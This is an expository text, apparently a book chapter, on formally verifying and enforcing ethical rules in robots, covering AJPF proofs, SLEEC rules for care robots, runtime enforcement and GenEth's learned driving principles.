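Three tasks are also enough to rule out circles. When every pair has a winner, any circle among four or five tasks contains a circle of three, which the constrained environment excludes.

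This reasoning makes it very likely that the result holds for five tasks, but the reasoning depends on the selection code comparing every pair of tasks, however many there are. AJPF did not check this, because the translation uses a logical condition in place of the Python loop that compares the tasks.

### A proof and an experiment that disagreed

An earlier attempt shows how much can depend on the model. In 2015, Dennis and colleagues applied AJPF to the e-puck robots' consequence engine. They rewrote the engine in Java and put it in a simulated world of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. A robot and two people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

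AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove the weaker property that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that the first person never fell and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875, so the modelled robot always saved at least one person and saved both about 28% of the time. The real e-puck saved both proxies in only 9% of runs. In 42% of runs it saved neither, which never happened in the model.

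Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid. The real robot lost both proxies by dithering on the way, but a robot that can reach any square in one step has no time to do so. In the model, the robot also always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which left the hole between the robot and the second person.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) calls such differences between a design-time model and the world the reality gap. It also cites evidence that rough models can be very useful for finding faults. In one study of a robot's field tests, a low-fidelity simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs. The grid also showed that the hole could block a rescue, but its probabilities did not apply to the real robots.

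Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the person or the robot could fall into the hole, and either could collide with something. AJPF proved that the engine chose an action that put the person in the hole only if every other action would too. It also proved that the engine let the robot fall only if every other action would make the person or the robot fall, or make the person collide with something.

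The second result confirms the intended priorities, but it also means that the robot would destroy itself to avoid a minor bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language could not express exceptions for cases like this. Bremner and colleagues learned from the same study that it was hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code tightly integrated into a larger Python program, so they wrote a separate library for the ethical rules and automated the translation.

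### Ranking plans in an emergency

Other studies used AJPF on agents with more varied ethical rules than Asimov's. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that an agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the agent, called Ethan, assumes normal operation is already ethical and reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, when the robot may need plans from a planning or learning system that is hard to verify. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it would violate.

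Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes how Ethan compares two plans. Ethan sets aside the violations they share and compares the most serious one left in each plan. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If those two violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

In one of her examples, an autonomous aircraft has three options. Turning left would damage the aircraft and airport equipment. Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit people. Continuing might cause a collision with a crewed aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so that damage cancels out, and the comparison is between damaged equipment and a risk to people. If harm to people ranks as worse than damage to property, turning left is better than turning right. It is also better than continuing, which endangers the people in the other aircraft, so Ethan turns left.

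The team varied the inputs in three ways:

- They used unnamed plans with every possible combination of violations, and checked that the aircraft always chose the least unethical one.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was free.
- They varied whether each plan succeeded, and again checked that the aircraft chose the least unethical option.

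The check with unnamed plans tests the ranking rule in general. The road-and-field check is narrower, but people can judge whether its result is acceptable without knowing anything about the ranking rule. Bremner and colleagues point out that the 2016 agent was part of a hypothetical system written in a special-purpose language, whereas theirs ran on a robot. But Ethan could use different rankings in different situations, while the 2019 module always applied the same one.

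### Rules that change with the situation

Ethan received its rankings from outside, with no account of how they should change. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) added a way to handle such changes. Its agent, Juno, uses the HERA library to judge actions in a smart home, where it can turn on lights or a games console, or evacuate the house. Each context consists of a condition, such as "there is a fire", and the changes it makes to the agent's values. Leaving the house normally carries a small penalty, which falls to zero in a fire.

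Users may want to change these values themselves, for instance when their views on children's screen time change. Trial and error is a reasonable way to test a new setting for the console but not a new setting for fires. AJPF therefore searched through all combinations and sequences of contexts for a case that violated this property:

□(B(fire) → ◊D(evacuate))

If Juno believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. This property held for both a utilitarian version of the agent and a Kantian one, which refuses to use people merely as a means to someone else's goal. The two versions can behave differently in everyday situations. For example, if the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television, only the utilitarian version turns on the console to keep them quiet.

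Dennis calls this kind of property a sanity check. It tests whether the rules lead to something nearly everyone would reject, such as leaving people in a burning house. Her slides include a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Safety was worth 10 points, switching on the lights took away 1, and being able to see was worth either 0 or 2, depending on the context. People could leave only if they could see, and the home could take an action only if the consequences were good on balance.

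During a fire at night, being able to see is worth 0. Switching on the lights loses a point and gains nothing, so the home is not allowed to do it. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out, so it has no good consequences either. The home therefore does nothing, even though each of its rules looks reasonable.

Checking the fire property would expose this fault, because the home never tries to evacuate. However, D(evacuate) requires only an attempt. A home that sounded the alarm in total darkness would pass this check even if nobody could find the door. To prove that people get out, engineers would also have to model the people and the building.

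### Checks on the rules and ties between them

Recent work has looked for faults in the rules before an agent uses them. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, study rules whose conditions can be partly true, so that a risk can be "high" to some degree. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which conclusions can follow from which conditions, and search it for four kinds of fault:

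- incompleteness, such as a rule with a condition that nothing can ever make true
- inconsistency, when rules lead to contradictory conclusions from the same facts
- circularity, when a chain of rules leads back to its starting point
- redundancy, when a rule adds nothing to the others.

These checks don't require ethical judgement, so engineers can run them early. They find rules that cannot work as written, but a consistent and complete set of rules can still be bad.

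The program in *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives each ethical property a priority and counts how many properties each action violates, starting at the highest priority. An action that breaks a strict rule is inadmissible if any alternative breaks no strict rule. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that the ethical model cannot decide between them. A person can then make the choice or add a missing property. This is more useful to an inspector than the response of the 2019 module, which chooses nothing when there is a complete tie.

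Drechsler and Plump illustrate the program with short examples, such as whether to lie to an attacker who asks where someone is. They emphasise that any guarantee depends on how the program describes the situation. If it labels a manipulative message as honest advice, its choice can be formally correct but inappropriate.

### What lies outside the proof

The same limit applies to the 2019 result, and it covers more than mistaken perception. AJPF took the results of the comparisons as inputs, so it never checked the code that produces them. The manuscript's formal definition of "better" is reversed, so a task that brings the person closer to danger counts as an improvement. If the Python code contained this error, the robot would prefer the more dangerous tasks, but all the properties would still hold and the exhaustive search would not find the fault. The few trials show that the code does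 not contain the error, because the robot intercepted the proxy.

For the same reason, the proof does not depend on the thresholds. Engineers could reduce the safe distance from 1.5 m to 10 cm, and every property would still hold. The proof also does not cover the accuracy of the simulation, which misjudged the robots' walking times, or the quality of the planner's suggestions. The first property compares only the suggested tasks, so if all of them lead the person into danger, the module satisfies the property by choosing the least bad one.

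Translating the program from Python to Java is another possible source of error. Java PathFinder is relatively slow, but it normally searches the actual program. Bremner and colleagues used it on a Java model of a Python program, so the search was slow and still didn't check the original code. They recommend developing a checker that works directly on Python.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

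A run-time monitor, a small program that observes a robot as it works and reports when a stated condition fails, can detect some of these gaps. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write down their assumptions about the environment once, and a tool turns those assumptions into both the constrained environment for AJPF and a monitor for the finished robot. If the monitor detects a broken assumption, the robot is in a situation that the proof does not cover. Bremner and colleagues do not report using such a monitor in the NAO experiments.

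Monitors have worked on other robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of specialists in robotics and formal methods, describes a robotic arm for collecting space debris. Its developers deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. Tests on physical hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed fine in simulation. In another project, a monitor checked the distance between a simulated warehouse robot and a human worker.

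A monitor for the 2019 module could easily detect a circular ranking or a complete tie, since both are visible in the comparison results. It could also detect a poor simulation within seconds by comparing the person's predicted path with their actual path. It would help much less with faulty perception if it relied on the same cameras as the robot.

Engineers must also decide what the robot should do when a monitor raises an alarm. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but stopping is unsafe when a robot is on its way to intercept someone walking towards danger.

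## Turning people's values into rules that can be checked and enforced

A robot can obey its rules in every possible execution and still treat people badly if the rules are poor. Asimov's laws were adequate for a demonstration with two NAO robots, but a robot that works in someone's home needs rules that reflect what its users and their carers expect and what the law requires, and that are precise enough for software to check.

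Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process for turning people's values into rules that can be checked and enforced. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms the rules express.

1. **Capabilities:** the team lists what the robot can perceive and do.
2. **Elicitation:** ethicists, lawyers, users and others write rules for using those capabilities.
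3. **Consistency checks:** software searches the rules for contradictions and gaps.
4. **Implementation:** engineers build the rules into the robot.
5. **Verification:** software checks whether the robot's design obeys the rules.

If a later stage exposes a problem, the team returns to an earlier one. If nobody can solve the problem, the project stops.

### From capabilities to rules

The list of capabilities comes first because it determines which norms matter. For instance, a robot with a camera needs norms about privacy. Norms can also require new capabilities. A robot with a duty of care towards someone who is unwell needs to be able to summon help.

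The developers of the ALMI care robot worked with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose its two tasks, helping to cook a pasta dish and calling for support in an emergency. Later work on norms added capabilities that neither task strictly needed. For example, the robot had to determine whether the user was busy before announcing a meal, and whether a fallen user agreed to a call for support.

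In the second stage, the participants start from broad principles drawn from ethical theory, professional codes, law, religion and custom. A program cannot check whether a robot "respects autonomy", so the participants choose a proxy that the robot can detect. For the care robot, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent to a call, which the robot identifies through speech recognition. The participants then write a rule for what the robot must do depending on the user's answer.

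Inspectors should examine the choice of proxy as carefully as the rule. A person on the floor may say no to an offer of help because they are fine, embarrassed or confused, but the robot stores the same value in each case, and every later check uses that value without verifying it.

The first draft of a rule usually has to be revised after discussion. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, describe an elicitation method that Beverley Townsend of York Law School and her colleagues published in 2022. Participants write a simple rule, look for situations in which it would violate a norm, add an exception, and repeat until they find no more. In a nursing-home example, the first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot should keep them closed and explain why. But if the user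 is also highly distressed, it should open them. The finished rule ranks relief from distress first, then privacy, then the user's request.

### How to write a rule and rank its exceptions

A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*", with an optional condition on the trigger and an optional time limit on the response. One or more exceptions can follow, each beginning with "unless". An exception is called a defeater, and it either cancels the normal response or replaces it with another. The rule about meals, for instance, reads:

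`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

Names with a capital letter are events, which happen at a particular moment. Names with a small letter are measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. The example uses three rules:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy: remind them later |
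| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues designed their rule language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists (*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, 2025). These experts found it easier to read than nested if-then-else statements when a rule had several exceptions. An "otherwise" clause specifies what the robot must do if it misses a deadline. Every ban needs a time limit, because a ban without one would disable the action permanently.

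When several exceptions to a rule apply, the last one listed takes precedence. If that exception has no response of its own, the rule requires nothing. Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, because a loud alarm next to someone is antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35 °C, the rule requires nothing, even if someone is nearby, because a probable fire outweighs concerns about filming a bystander.

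Researchers interpret such a list of exceptions in different ways. Suppose the air is at 40 °C and nobody is nearby. According to Getir Yaman and colleagues, the exception for heat is the last one that applies, so the drone need not do anything. Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as an exception to the one before it. Under their reading, heat matters only when a person is nearby, so the drone must sound its alarm. An inspector who has only the text of the rule cannot tell which behaviour to expect.

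### When a fall and a fire coincide

A robot cannot always obey both R2 and R3, although each looks reasonable alone. If the user falls and refuses help, R3 bans the call for a set time, but R2 requires the same call if a smoke alarm sounds during that time. Calinescu and colleagues set the ban at four minutes in their table of rules but give it as three in their explanation of the conflict. The calculation here uses the four minutes in the rule.

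Suppose the user falls and refuses at minute 0, and the alarm sounds at minute *a*. R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. The rules conflict if the ban covers that whole period, which happens when *a* + 2 ≤ 4, that is, when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

| Alarm after the fall | Period for the call | Time available with a 4-minute ban | Time available with a 1-minute ban |
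|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 to 2 | none | 1 minute |
| 1 minute | 1 to 3 | none | 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2 to 4 | none | 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 3 to 5 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

With a three-minute ban, the conflict would arise only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues write that it arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes, which is too long whether the ban lasts three minutes or four. If the alarm sounded at minute 3, the robot could wait for the four-minute ban to end and still call in time.

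They resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm comes after the fall, the deadline for the call is at least two minutes after the fall, so the robot always has at least a minute to make it.

The rules can still clash if the smoke alarm comes first. If the robot has not called a minute and a half after the alarm, and the user then falls and refuses help, the call is due within 30 seconds but the ban lasts for 60. Getir Yaman and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in the drone's rules. The drone had to fly home within a minute because its battery was low, but 13 seconds later it sounded its alarm, which banned it from flying home for five minutes. The care robot can avoid this by calling promptly after every smoke alarm, although R2 allows it to wait.

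Shortening the ban from four minutes to one also weakens the effect of the user's refusal. After one minute, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot may call support against the user's wishes. But the shorter ban helps users who change their minds. Under the language's formal definitions, the user's answer is checked only once, when the fall triggers the rule, so someone who says no and then asks for help 30 seconds later has to wait until the ban ends.

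The team could instead have split the call into two actions, one for calling a carer and one for calling the fire brigade. R2 and R3 conflict only because both concern the same call, but a person who declines a carer's help has not declined the fire brigade's. The ban on calling a carer could then last as long as people thought right. A logical check can show that each repair removes the conflict, but the people who wrote the rules have to choose which one to use.

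### When the user cannot answer

R3 also fails a user who is unconscious, as the first section of the home-care example showed. Someone who cannot speak does not assent, so the rule bans the call for four minutes and never requires one afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues repair this by applying the ban only to users who are responsive. The new rule, R3′, includes both changes:

| State of the person on the floor | Original rule R3 | Repaired rule R3′ |
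|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | Do not call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

After the repair, the team returns to the first stage, because the robot now needs a way to detect whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to check for a response.

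Errors in that check have different consequences. If the robot misses a quiet "no", it calls support for someone who did not want it. If it mistakes a noise from the television for a reply, it classes an unconscious person as responsive and unwilling, so it has no duty to call and the original fault recurs.

### Two ways to check the rules

Different checking methods detected the two faults. Getir Yaman and colleagues' method compares rules in pairs and detects the clash between R2 and R3. It uses a process algebra, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. Their tool turns each rule into a small process that imposes no restriction until the rule's trigger occurs, and then allows only behaviour that satisfies the rule's response. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time that passes.

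The model checker FDR then runs two of these processes side by side. An event they share can happen only if both allow it, and both receive the same values for the measures. In the fall and fire case, the process for R2 does not let the clock pass the deadline without a call, while the process for R3 does not allow the call. If neither time nor any event can move forward, FDR reports a conflict and returns the sequence that led to it. It also reports a conflict if time can continue but nothing else can ever happen.

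The same method finds redundant rules. If the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds, a second rule that merely requires it to sound the alarm is redundant. The method only has to check pairs of rules that share an event. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most robots to have tens of rules rather than hundreds, and a set of 39 rules has at most 741 pairs to check.

Some problems appear only when three or more rules are checked together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example with a dressing robot. One rule requires a signal when the user asks for open curtains, and another requires the robot to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. Together they make redundant a third rule, which requires the curtains to be open within 30 minutes of the request. Neither of the first two rules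 makes it redundant alone, so comparing rules in pairs would miss the problem.

Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic. It then searches for a sequence of events, with times and measured values, that meets a given set of conditions. Different conditions reveal different faults:

- **Redundancy:** the robot cannot break a certain rule while obeying all the others, so that rule adds nothing.
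- **Over-restrictiveness:** the robot cannot achieve one of its stated purposes while obeying all the rules.
- **Insufficiency:** the robot can obey all the rules while something happens that people have said must not happen.
- **Conflict:** the robot can reach a situation, without having broken any rule, in which every possible next step will break one.

The case of the unconscious user is an example of over-restrictiveness. The tool can detect the problem only if someone has written down that the robot should get help for an unresponsive person, because the logic contains no information about falls or injuries.

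Conflicts are the hardest to find because the tool must rule out every possible future. It looks for a required action whose whole time window is covered by bans, as in the first three rows of the table for the fall and the fire. Any conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss some indirect ones. For each fault, the tool highlights the words in the rules that cause it and, where possible, gives an example of events that lead to it. This lets people without technical training discuss a repair.

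### What the checks found in nine projects

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone that detects tree diseases, an autonomous car and the ALMI robot. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They produced 233 rules, 15 to 39 per system, and reviewed them by hand before using the tool.

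| Fault | Genuine cases |
|---|---|
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Rules too restrictive for a stated purpose | 2 |
| Rules insufficient to prevent a stated concern | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The tool also raised six concerns about insufficient rules, but the participants dismissed these concerns as spurious. It analysed each system in less than a minute. Every rule could be obeyed in at least one situation, which the researchers attribute to the manual review. Each of the 20 conflicts involved only two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances, so a human reader could easily miss them.

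More than half of the faults were gaps, and all nine systems had them. The most common repair was therefore to add a new rule, which participants did in 60% of cases. They refined an existing rule in 23% and deleted or merged rules in the rest. The rules for one system, which monitors whether drivers are paying attention, had prevented it from achieving two of its main purposes.

The participants often needed a long discussion to decide whether a gap was genuine. They debated, for example, whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that tracked their health. The tool could show only that the rules allowed it.

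All eight participants were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the tool, but the participants' praise for its explanations is weak evidence that outsiders would find them clear. The study had no control group, so it does not show how many of the faults a second careful reading would have found. The participants estimated that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours.

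### From the rules to the robot's design

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each term in the rules to something in the robot's software, such as the output of its fall detector. They can use the rules to label training data, so the robot learns to tell acceptable situations from unacceptable ones. They also build guardrails, which are run-time checks that restrict the robot's actions when a rule applies.

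A rule can change when it is implemented in software. Calinescu and colleagues write that the guardrail for R3′ blocks a call after a fall unless the user assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. An engineer who followed that sentence literally would block the call when the user is unconscious, which is the fault R3′ was meant to fix. The sentence also gives the smoke alarm priority over a refusal. That priority would remove the remaining conflict between the two rules, but neither rule mentions it.

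The fifth stage is meant to catch such differences. It checks a design that engineers have drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, whereas the checks on BDI decision modules examined a translation of the program. A tool converts the diagram into the same process algebra as the rules, so FDR can compare the design with the rules.

A robot does many things that its rules never mention, so the comparison ignores every event that does not appear in the rule. The design conforms to the rule if, in every possible run, the remaining events form a sequence that the rule allows, given the same values of the measures. The robot can therefore cook or charge its battery freely as long as its calls for support happen when they should.

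The faulty care-robot design that put the current task before an emergency failed this check against R3. After the fall, the counterexample continues as follows:

1. Three time steps pass before the robot stops fetching ingredients for a meal.
2. Two more pass before it establishes that the user agrees to a call.
3. It calls emergency support.

Each step represents a minute, so the call comes five minutes after the fall and breaks the four-minute limit. One possible repair is to make the robot drop its task at once. It would then have met the deadline, because getting the user's agreement took only two minutes.

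Once a design passes, existing tools can generate code from it, which reduces the risk of translation errors. The method still depends on the design being a manageable size, particularly because FDR is not optimised for models that include time. Getir Yaman and colleagues see automated theorem proving as a promising alternative. The tools are now mature enough to teach. In *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) take researchers and engineers through elicitation, rule checks and conformance, with a robot that helps people dress as the example.

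### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Many robots have no design model that FDR could check, or include learned components that are hard to model. For these robots, engineers can add a separate program that applies the rules during operation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

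The program works in a loop. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules use, such as "the user is not exercising". An enforcer evaluates the rules to determine what the robot must do. An executor then converts that obligation into tasks, which replace whatever the robot had planned. The rules are in a separate file, so their authors can change them without rewriting the robot's software, even while the robot is running.

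De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules and generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions. The robot received the obligation that the rules required in every case. The obligation arrived an average of 76 ms after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 ms. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 ms of this on average, and communication and other processing took most of the rest. Such a delay hardly matters for rules with deadlines in minutes.

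Tests of whether the method could handle more rules used 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. Each set was tested 50 times. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses and stayed below 300 ms for about half of the sets. It averaged 15 ms for a set about the size of one written for an autonomous car, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for rule sets of realistic size.

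In the tests, a program supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to recognise that a patient was tired or asleep. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked the user how to continue. That prototype did not yet support time limits, which rules such as R2 and R3 depend on.

The expected answers in the 750 tests came from the rules, so a perfect score shows only that the program applies them as intended. The mealtime rule shows how much this leaves open. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. It has three exceptions, in this order:

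- If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently.
- If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- If they are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts a nurse.

The enforcer follows Troquard and colleagues in treating each exception as an exception to the one before. The last exception therefore applies only to a patient who is asleep, in REM sleep and at risk. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat, and this rule doesn't alert the nurse. If the last applicable exception always took precedence, as in Getir Yaman and colleagues' version of the language, the nurse would get an alert whenever a patient was at risk. A test whose expected answer is based on Troquard and colleagues' reading will mark the reminder as correct.

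De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately chose a similar order for their exercise rule, in which the robot first encourages a patient who did too few repetitions and only then considers physical problems. They say the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules. An inspector would also need to examine that program, since the rules alone would not show whether a patient in pain gets help.

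### Whose values the rules express

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts whether the rules were clear, complete, correct and in line with ethical concerns. The experts generally approved, and their suggestions led to several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The researchers chose the experts because they were available and knew the subject. All four worked in computer science or related fields and had published research on SLEEC rules, so they could judge whether the rules were well written but could not speak for the patients or nurses affected by them.

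Even this small group disagreed about how to interpret one rule, which lets the robot share a patient's data only if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. Two reviewers thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it simply reflected a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the legal interpretation. The robot behaves the same way under both, but the difference would matter if someone later wanted to adapt the rule to a patient's preferences, because a rule about autonomy is easier to adapt than one the law imposes.

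The rule set records which principles each clause supports and which it sacrifices, so an inspector can see each trade-off at once and ask who approved it. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they must wait, unless their blood sugar is low. The researchers mark this clause as good for the patient's health but bad for their dignity and autonomy. Some patients might gladly accept it as part of their treatment, but others might find it insulting to have a robot refuse them food.

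Calinescu and colleagues want elicitation to involve a representative group, including users and regulators as well as ethicists, lawyers and developers. They acknowledge that these people may interpret the same value differently and that some values conflict, as when greater transparency reduces privacy. A list of exceptions can record how such a dispute is resolved, and the ranking can differ from rule to rule, unlike the fixed order of laws in the 2019 ethical layer. But the list doesn't provide a way to resolve the dispute. Calinescu and colleagues call for better deliberation methods so that participants can negotiate a ranking they all accept.

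Some preferences remain unknown until the robot has a specific user. A person who lives alone may want the robot to call for help after a fall regardless of what they say, while another may want it never to call without permission. Because the rules are replaceable, accommodating both is technically easy, but each change could introduce a new conflict, so the team would have to repeat the checks. The software can run these within a minute, but discussing the results takes much longer. Feng and colleagues estimate that developing, collecting and evaluating their nine sets of rules took about 140 hours.

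Discussion cannot produce rules for every situation. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they concede that no established test shows when a set of rules is sufficient. The tools can search for gaps only in relation to the purposes and concerns that people have listed. De Sanctis and colleagues face the same difficulty because they define an ethically acceptable state as one in which no rule calls for action. This definition assumes that the rules are complete, and they admit that theirs may not be.

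Calinescu and colleagues argue that some robots should never reach the market. The participants may fail to agree, a necessary capability may be too expensive or impossible to build, or the robot may become useless once the team removes its troublesome features. They consider cancelling the project in such cases a good outcome, because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of use and may show where better regulation or technology is needed.

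Because the team can cancel the project, it does not have to force an agreement. The option to cancel offers no protection against a gap that nobody notices, since the team would then complete every stage and deploy the robot. Cancelling also has a downside for the people the robot was meant to help. Someone who lives alone and falls might have been better off with an imperfect robot than with none, which is a reason to include future users in the decision to cancel as well as in writing the rules.

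## Inspecting controllers that learn

Writing a general rule is often harder than judging a particular case. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue that ethicists agree about many individual dilemmas, and that a program can infer the principle behind their answers. Their program, GenEth, learns from examples, as neural networks do, but it produces a short list of conditions that a person can read.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' judgements

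The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. For each situation, an ethicist names the features that matter, scores both options (taking control or leaving the driver in charge) on each feature, and decides which option is better overall. For each feature, GenEth then subtracts the worse option's score from the better option's. A positive difference means the better option also does better on that feature.

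| Situation | Better option | Avoiding collisions | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
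| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with another car close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is not braking for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth begins with a principle under which every option is preferable to every other. It then adds restrictions until the principle is consistent with all the ethicist's judgements and none of their opposites. After case 1, the principle requires that the preferred option lose no more than 1 point on autonomy. Case 2 does not meet this requirement because taking control loses 2 points, so GenEth also counts an option as preferable if it gains at least 1 point on staying in lane.

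After all six cases, an option is preferable if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. It gains at least 1 point on staying in lane.
2. It gains at least 1 point on avoiding collisions.
3. It gains at least 1 point on preventing harm.
4. It gains at least 1 point on the speed limit and loses no more than 1 on preventing harm.
5. It loses no more than 1 point on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

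Anyone can check this list by hand. For instance, case 5 meets condition 4 and case 1 meets condition 5, although the paper's text swaps the two cases.

A reader can also find situations that the six cases did not cover. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car considers steering back. Steering back gains 2 points on staying in lane, so condition 1 makes it preferable, however much harm it causes. Leaving the driver in charge gains points on preventing harm, so condition 3 makes that preferable too. The principle therefore ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. An ethicist could add the swerving driver as a seventh case.

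If an ethicist gives different verdicts on two cases with the same scores, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

They chose inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules, partly because it needs few examples. It also lets a robot justify a choice by citing the condition it applied and the cases that produced that condition.

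### The ethical Turing test

To check the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson gave GenEth and five ethicists the same dilemmas and counted how often the ethicists' answers matched GenEth's. They call this an ethical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. The 28 questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

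The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. There was no dilemma in which a majority disagreed with it. The most disputed area was whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

This is a test of validation, but two features make the result look better than it is. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, which its principles were built to fit. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the other four ethicists' individual rates range from 75% to 89%.

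The test also supplied the facts, whereas a car using the principle would have to detect the hay bale and the vehicle behind, and estimate the harm, before it could apply any of the conditions.

### Why proofs about rules do not carry over to neural controllers

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It may learn to keep a knife away from people, but an engineer cannot look up a rule about knives in it, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that training has adjusted together.

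Model checking worked on the 2019 ethical layer because the decision module received only a few kinds of input, such as which of two tasks was better for the person. A camera supplies far more, since even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values. If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, so no search could try them all.

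Stating the property is also difficult. The formula for the first law referred to the person's distance from danger, which the decision module stored as a named variable. A network has no such variable, so engineers would first have to work out which of its internal values, if any, represent a person in danger.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe the flattening problem, in which one function both pursues the task and respects the norms. Engineers cannot test the norms separately, and a person who objects to the robot's behaviour has no rule to challenge. Norms that exist only implicitly in a network also tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

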